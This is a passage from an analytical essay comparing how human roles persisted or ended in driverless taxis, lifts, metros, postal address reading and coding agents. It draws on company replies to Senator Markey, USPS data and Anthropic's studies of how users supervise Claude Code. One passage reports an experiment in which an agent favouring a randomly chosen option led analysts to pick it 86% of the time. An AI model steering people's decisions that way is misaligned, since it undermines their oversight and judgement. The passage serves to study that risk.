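The seven companies that refused to tell Senator Markey how often assistants step in gave several reasons. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that operating details were proprietary. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past figures to predict future ones, and that companies measure it too differently for a fair comparison. Nuro warned that details of its operations could expose security weaknesses. Tesla cited trade secrets and left the question out of its itemised answers. Zoox explained at length how its assistants work but gave no rate.

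Waymo went furthest in its reply, saying that software improvements had "materially reduced the rate of RA [remote assistance] requests per mile over time" and that it expected the decline to continue. It gave no figures, calling them trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the system, because the software resolves a "vast majority" of them before an assistant answers.

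The objection to comparing companies is fair, since a cautious car that requests help early and then solves the problem itself would look worse than one that requests help only when it is stuck. But the objection doesn't apply to publishing one company's trend. Waymo could choose a fixed definition, such as requests that a person answered and that changed what the car did, set the rate for its first year at 100, and publish only later rates relative to that. Competitors would learn how fast Waymo was improving but not how often its cars request help. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

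The number of requests for help per mile would test convergence better than any figure now public, because it directly measures the work that people still do. Crashes are rare, and many depend on other drivers. Disengagement counts depended on how cautious the safety drivers were, and California no longer collects them. Requests for help are common enough to measure precisely. At one request every 100 miles, Waymo's fleet would make about 40,000 a week, so a change of a few percent would be obvious within days.

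Separate figures for each city would be even more informative. If the rate of help requests in Phoenix, where the service is oldest, kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling of mileage, that would support the optimists. If it levelled off there while the average for all cities rose, an outsider could distinguish the stall in Phoenix from the effect of expanding into new cities. The request rate would still need to be checked against the mistakes cars make without requesting help, because cars that became overconfident would also request help less often.

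The figures in Motional's reply are consistent with both convergence and a stall, because they give the share of remote interactions that involved one kind of problem, but not the total number. In 2022, about 90% of these interactions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles. The share fell to about 6% after the software improved at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Suppose Motional once had 100 interactions over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, the total is now about 11, and the need for human help has fallen by almost 90%. If the total is still 100, then 94 interactions now concern something else, and new kinds of problem have replaced the old one.

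In its reply, Motional also says that when a remote assistant approves or suggests a path, it can use that decision as training data for the whole fleet, which can reduce the need for later help. This is the loop that DAgger formalised, with the remote assistant as the expert.

### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026, it began giving some rides with no monitor aboard, but the human role that remained on those rides still differed from Waymo's.

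Tesla told Senator Markey in March 2026 that, besides giving advice, its remote operators can nudge a car forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less. Remote driving is meant to move a car from a bad position without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo has a much weaker tool, which can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. The company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

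Under SAE International's definitions, a Tesla operator who takes over the driving is a remote driver, not a remote assistant. Tesla says this is rare but doesn't say how often it happens, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitor's work has disappeared or partly moved to an office in Austin or Palo Alto. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Tesla's silence especially concerning for this reason.

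Tesla's crash record can't show whether its cars can drive safely without a human. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage or whether a person was supervising. IIHS found in July 2026 that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Crashes with a monitor in the car, like Tesla's supervised miles, are weak evidence of how the software performs alone.

A fair test of Tesla's unsupervised cars would not take long. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla would need about 920,000 unsupervised miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than that benchmark. It would need about 5.8 million such miles to show that they were no worse than Waymo's cars in the same city. Tesla was confident enough to remove the monitors, but judging whether that confidence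 was justified would require both crash counts and mileage.

### More incidents from a growing fleet

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. As the crowd left, Waymo's cars blocked intersections, leaving some people stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) summarised these events from a New York Times investigation. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) linked such problems to the company's expansion into new cities, where its cars repeatedly encountered situations they had no set response for.

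The number of incidents can rise without the rate rising. Waymo's fleet grew by about a third between February and August, so about a third more incidents would be expected if nothing else had changed.

The number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles has clearly grown, but the company's data don't show that the rate of harmful ones has changed. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported in October that crashes there had tripled as the fleet expanded, but that the rate per mile had fallen and most crashes were minor. Between the two editions of Waymo's data, injury crashes in the city rose from 34 to 58, while their rate per million miles went from 0.90 in the earlier driving to 0.82 in the newer miles. Crashes with an airbag deployment rose from 8 to 19, and their rate went from 0.21 to 0.38. These more severe crashes are so few that both changes in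 rate could be due to chance.

Blocked intersections and burning fireworks are harder to judge than crashes. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, point out that a ride can go badly wrong without a crash, and crash comparisons leave such rides out. Nobody publishes a consistent count of these incidents, so outsiders can't calculate a rate per mile. The July 4 incident could also count as one failure or as one for every car in the way. If crowds regularly trap many cars at once, a larger fleet could block more streets per event even as each car became more reliable.

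California's new reports of immobilised cars could help answer the question. Dividing the number of these failures by Waymo's mileage in the state would show whether they are becoming rarer per mile.

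## Other systems in which people left or stayed

Driverless taxis are too new to show which of their remaining human roles will last. Lifts have run without operators for about seventy years, and some metro lines have run without drivers for more than forty. The US Postal Service has been working to automate its letter mail since 1982. In each system one human role shrank or ended while others survived, and the system's surroundings often affected this as much as the number of failures engineers had corrected. AI agents that write software have a much shorter history, but there are good records of how people supervise them.

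### Lifts and metros

Early lifts needed an operator to start the car, stop it level with the floor and work the doors. Push-button lifts that needed no operator existed by the early twentieth century, but most large office buildings kept operators until the 1950s.

A lift has few situations to handle because it moves along one line, in a shaft that keeps out nearly everything else, and the passengers decide where it goes. It also has an unusually good way to stop safely. If the car descends too fast, a mechanical brake clamps it to its rails. The brake responds only to speed, so engineers didn't have to foresee everything that could make the car fall.

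A stopped lift can still trap its passengers, so somebody has to answer the emergency phone, and a mechanic or firefighter has to get people out. Lifts also still need inspectors and repair crews. None of these people has to ride in the lift, so one mechanic can look after many lifts.

Metro trains face more varied situations, because people can fall or climb onto the track. Fully driverless lines, such as those that opened in Kobe in 1981 and Lille in 1983, need a way to deal with this. When Paris converted its Line 1, which dates from 1900, to driverless operation, it installed doors along the platform edges. Other systems use sensors that stop the trains when something gets onto the track.

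Automating a train's driving does not by itself remove the staff on board. London's Victoria line has had automatic driving since 1968, but an operator still sits in each cab, works the doors and deals with faults. Trains on the city's Docklands Light Railway have no driver's cab, but a member of staff rides on board and can drive if necessary. Correcting more driving errors would not end either job, because most of the work is not driving.

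On lines with no staff aboard, people in a control room watch the trains and platforms, speak to passengers and decide what to do when something breaks. Stopping a train is safe at first, but a train stuck in a tunnel blocks the line, and its passengers may not stay aboard. In July 2014, Vancouver's SkyTrain broke down twice within a week. Trains stood still for hours, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track.

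Faults like these also limit how far a metro can cut its staff. Suppose a line runs 40 trains and each needs hands-on help once every 2,000 hours, so the whole line gets one call every 50 hours. If somebody must reach any train within ten minutes, the line may still need six people spread along it at all times. Making the faults ten times rarer would not reduce that number, because it depends on the distance between trains and staff. Metros can give these people other work between calls, such as helping passengers and checking tickets.

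### Reading addresses

When a sorting machine at the US Postal Service (USPS) can't read an address, it sends an image to a remote encoding center, where a worker called a keyer types in the missing information. A keyer usually needs only a few seconds, and the letter can wait.

Officials repeatedly misjudged how long this work would last. In 1991, they expected better machines to phase it out eventually. By 1995, they had no phase-out date and planned up to 75 centers, keying the equivalent of 23 billion letters a year, according to *Postal Service* (1995), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. USPS never had more than 55 centers. Mayer's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) reports that computers could sort 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% by mid-1999. The gain came from new recognition software that could read many kinds of handwriting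 better at once, and correcting one misread envelope at a time could hardly have achieved it in two years.

USPS closed 30 remote encoding centers between September 1999 and the end of 2001. According to *Postal Operations*, a USPS report, 20 were left in 2002. In 2005 there were 15. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* announced the closures that would leave two in 2010. The center in Salt Lake City has been the only one since 2013 or 2014. When it opened in 1994, USPS expected it to operate for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016).

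The number of images is a better measure of the remaining work than the number of centers, which can't fall below one until the work ends. The table compares the number of images with the volume of First-Class Mail, the class that includes most personal letters, using USPS's *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926*. The totals from 2021 on are daily averages multiplied by 365.

| Year | Centers | Images sent to keyers | Images per 100 pieces of First-Class Mail |
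|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | 19 |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | 3.2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1.7 billion | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1.1 billion | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.84 billion | 1.9 |

Some images show parcels or other classes of mail, so the last column is an index, not an exact share. Keyers handled roughly 11% of all mail in 1997, if the total was close to the 177 billion pieces that GAO gives for 1994. In 2024, they handled about 0.7% of the 112.5 billion pieces in USPS's *Postal Facts*. That agrees with USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), which reports that machines can read about 99% of addresses.

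The number of images fell 23-fold in 27 years. Total mail fell by only about a third, so most of the decline came from a smaller share of mail needing a keyer. Much of that change came from better machines, and some came from people sending far fewer handwritten letters.

The number of images was still above zero and still falling in 2024. It fell by about 12% a year from 1997 to 2015, and by about 9% a year from then until 2024. The decline was uneven. Relative to First-Class Mail, the number of images was almost the same in 2021 as in 2015, which might have looked like a stall, but the number of images then halved in three years.

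If the decline continued at 9% a year, the work would take about 60 years to shrink to a single keyer's eight-hour shift. USPS would probably end the service before then by deciding to return the remaining mail or deliver it late. The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' magazine, reports that Canada Post representatives visited a center and decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. This requirement removes difficult inputs without improving the machine.

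The keyers have stayed busy partly because USPS gave them new work as the old work shrank. Large envelopes came first, then parcels and mail for people who had moved, and later customs forms. In 2015, machines could read about 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages. This is the moving frontier that Gray and Suri described, although here the new tasks did not make up for the lost ones. The centers once employed about 32,000 keyers, and by 2024 the last one had just over 730 employees.

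Some addresses also lack the information a machine would need. The Postal Record mentions an envelope addressed to "Grandma" and another for a yellow house across from a gas station. A keyer sent the second to the local post office, where somebody might know the house. Better handwriting recognition would not solve that problem, though a system with enough local knowledge might.

### Agents that ask and users who interrupt

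An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The study covered people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about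 five a day.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent even when it has not failed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had enough help to continue alone, or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

The agent's own reasons for stopping are even less like failures. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Like the keyer with the letter to "Grandma", the agent often lacked something that only someone else could supply. Correction could teach it to guess a user's preferences better, but cannot give it authority the user has not granted. Anthropic used its own model to sort these reasons, so the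 percentages are approximate.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval of each action with an automated check as the default for most users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Simple arithmetic shows why people might stop checking actions before they stop checking plans. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer notices the error, *C* the cost of the error and *k* the cost of the review. Reviewing is worthwhile if

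*dpC* > *k*

Suppose a review takes five seconds of a programmer's time, worth about ten cents. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer notices half the errors, reviewing is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $200. If errors become ten times rarer, and the reviewer becomes ten times less likely to notice each one because there is less to find, the threshold rises to $20,000. Most errors probably cost less than that, since only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's February study. But a mistaken plan can affect hundreds of actions, so it costs more, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that reviewers find much more to change in plans.

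A person who remains in charge may also decide less than they seem to. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the expected figure would be 50%, because the favoured option was chosen at random. The analysts' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agent chose well, though they were not necessarily wrong to agree, since the options may all have been reasonable.

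### Right once and right every time

An agent can work unsupervised only if it is consistently right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

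Much of that drop comes from repetition alone. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. It will get all the steps of a 100-step task right about 5% of the time. Finishing such a task nine times out of ten would require about 99.9% accuracy at each step. Real agents can do better than this because they can test their work and try again.

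The exam is also harder for the models than everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They limited the exam to single questions, so it does not measure how agents perform on long tasks.

Failures that come and go make a correction loop less reliable, because a fix can seem to work when it has done nothing. Suppose a model gets one question wrong on 10% of tries. After a useless fix, it still has a 90% chance of passing a single retest. Engineers would need 29 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen below 10%.

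More encouragingly for correction, the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A broad improvement in vision that removed all of these would cut errors almost fourfold, just as better handwriting recognition once removed much of the keyers' work. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text, so that improvement would probably have to come from something other than longer reasoning.

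### Variety, stopping and errors

Much of the difference between these systems comes from how varied their inputs are, how disruptive it is to stop, and how much harm an unnoticed error does.

| System | Variety of inputs | Cost of stopping | Cost of an unnoticed error | Role that ended or shrank | Roles that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Very low | Low, unless people are trapped | High | Operator | Mechanics, emergency-phone staff |
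| Driverless metros | Low | Moderate, high in a tunnel | High | Driver | Control-room and line staff |
| Address reading | High | Very low | Low | Most keyers | Keyers for difficult addresses |
| Coding agents | Very high | Low | Usually low, sometimes very high | Approver of each action | Users who set goals, answer questions and review plans |
| Driverless taxis | High | Moderate, high in a crowd or power cut | High | Safety driver | Remote assistants, field crews, engineers |

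Lift operators were removed even though a lift can kill people, so dangerous errors do not by themselves keep a person in a system. The danger determines how reliable the machine has to be, and that reliability is much easier to reach when the machine faces little variety. In address reading, by contrast, computers that could sort only 2% of hand-addressed mail were already useful, because they could pass the rest to keyers at little cost. But the low cost of passing mail to keyers also weakens the reason to remove the last of them. If a keyer can resolve an image in four seconds, USPS has little to gain from an expensive system that can read the final 1%.

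We can't use these five cases to separate the effects of the three conditions from other influences on staffing, such as wages, unions and public trust. Some lifts still had operators decades after the first push-button models appeared, which suggests that these influences matter. Similar influences may be keeping people involved in supervising coding agents. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew steadily in late 2025, with no jumps when it released better models, and concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

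Driverless taxis must handle varied inputs, and their errors are dangerous. Lifts and postal address reading are not close precedents because each shares only one of these features. Lift inputs vary little, and misreading an address is not dangerous. Coding agents come closer when they work on something that matters, and Anthropic still advises users to check such work themselves.

Operators can sometimes change the conditions a machine works in instead of waiting for the machine to improve. The Paris Métro put doors between its passengers and the track, and Canada Post required printed addresses. A programmer can let an agent work on a copy of the files, so that a mistake does little harm. Driverless taxi companies have fewer such options, because they can choose which streets to serve and when but can't keep everyone else off those streets.
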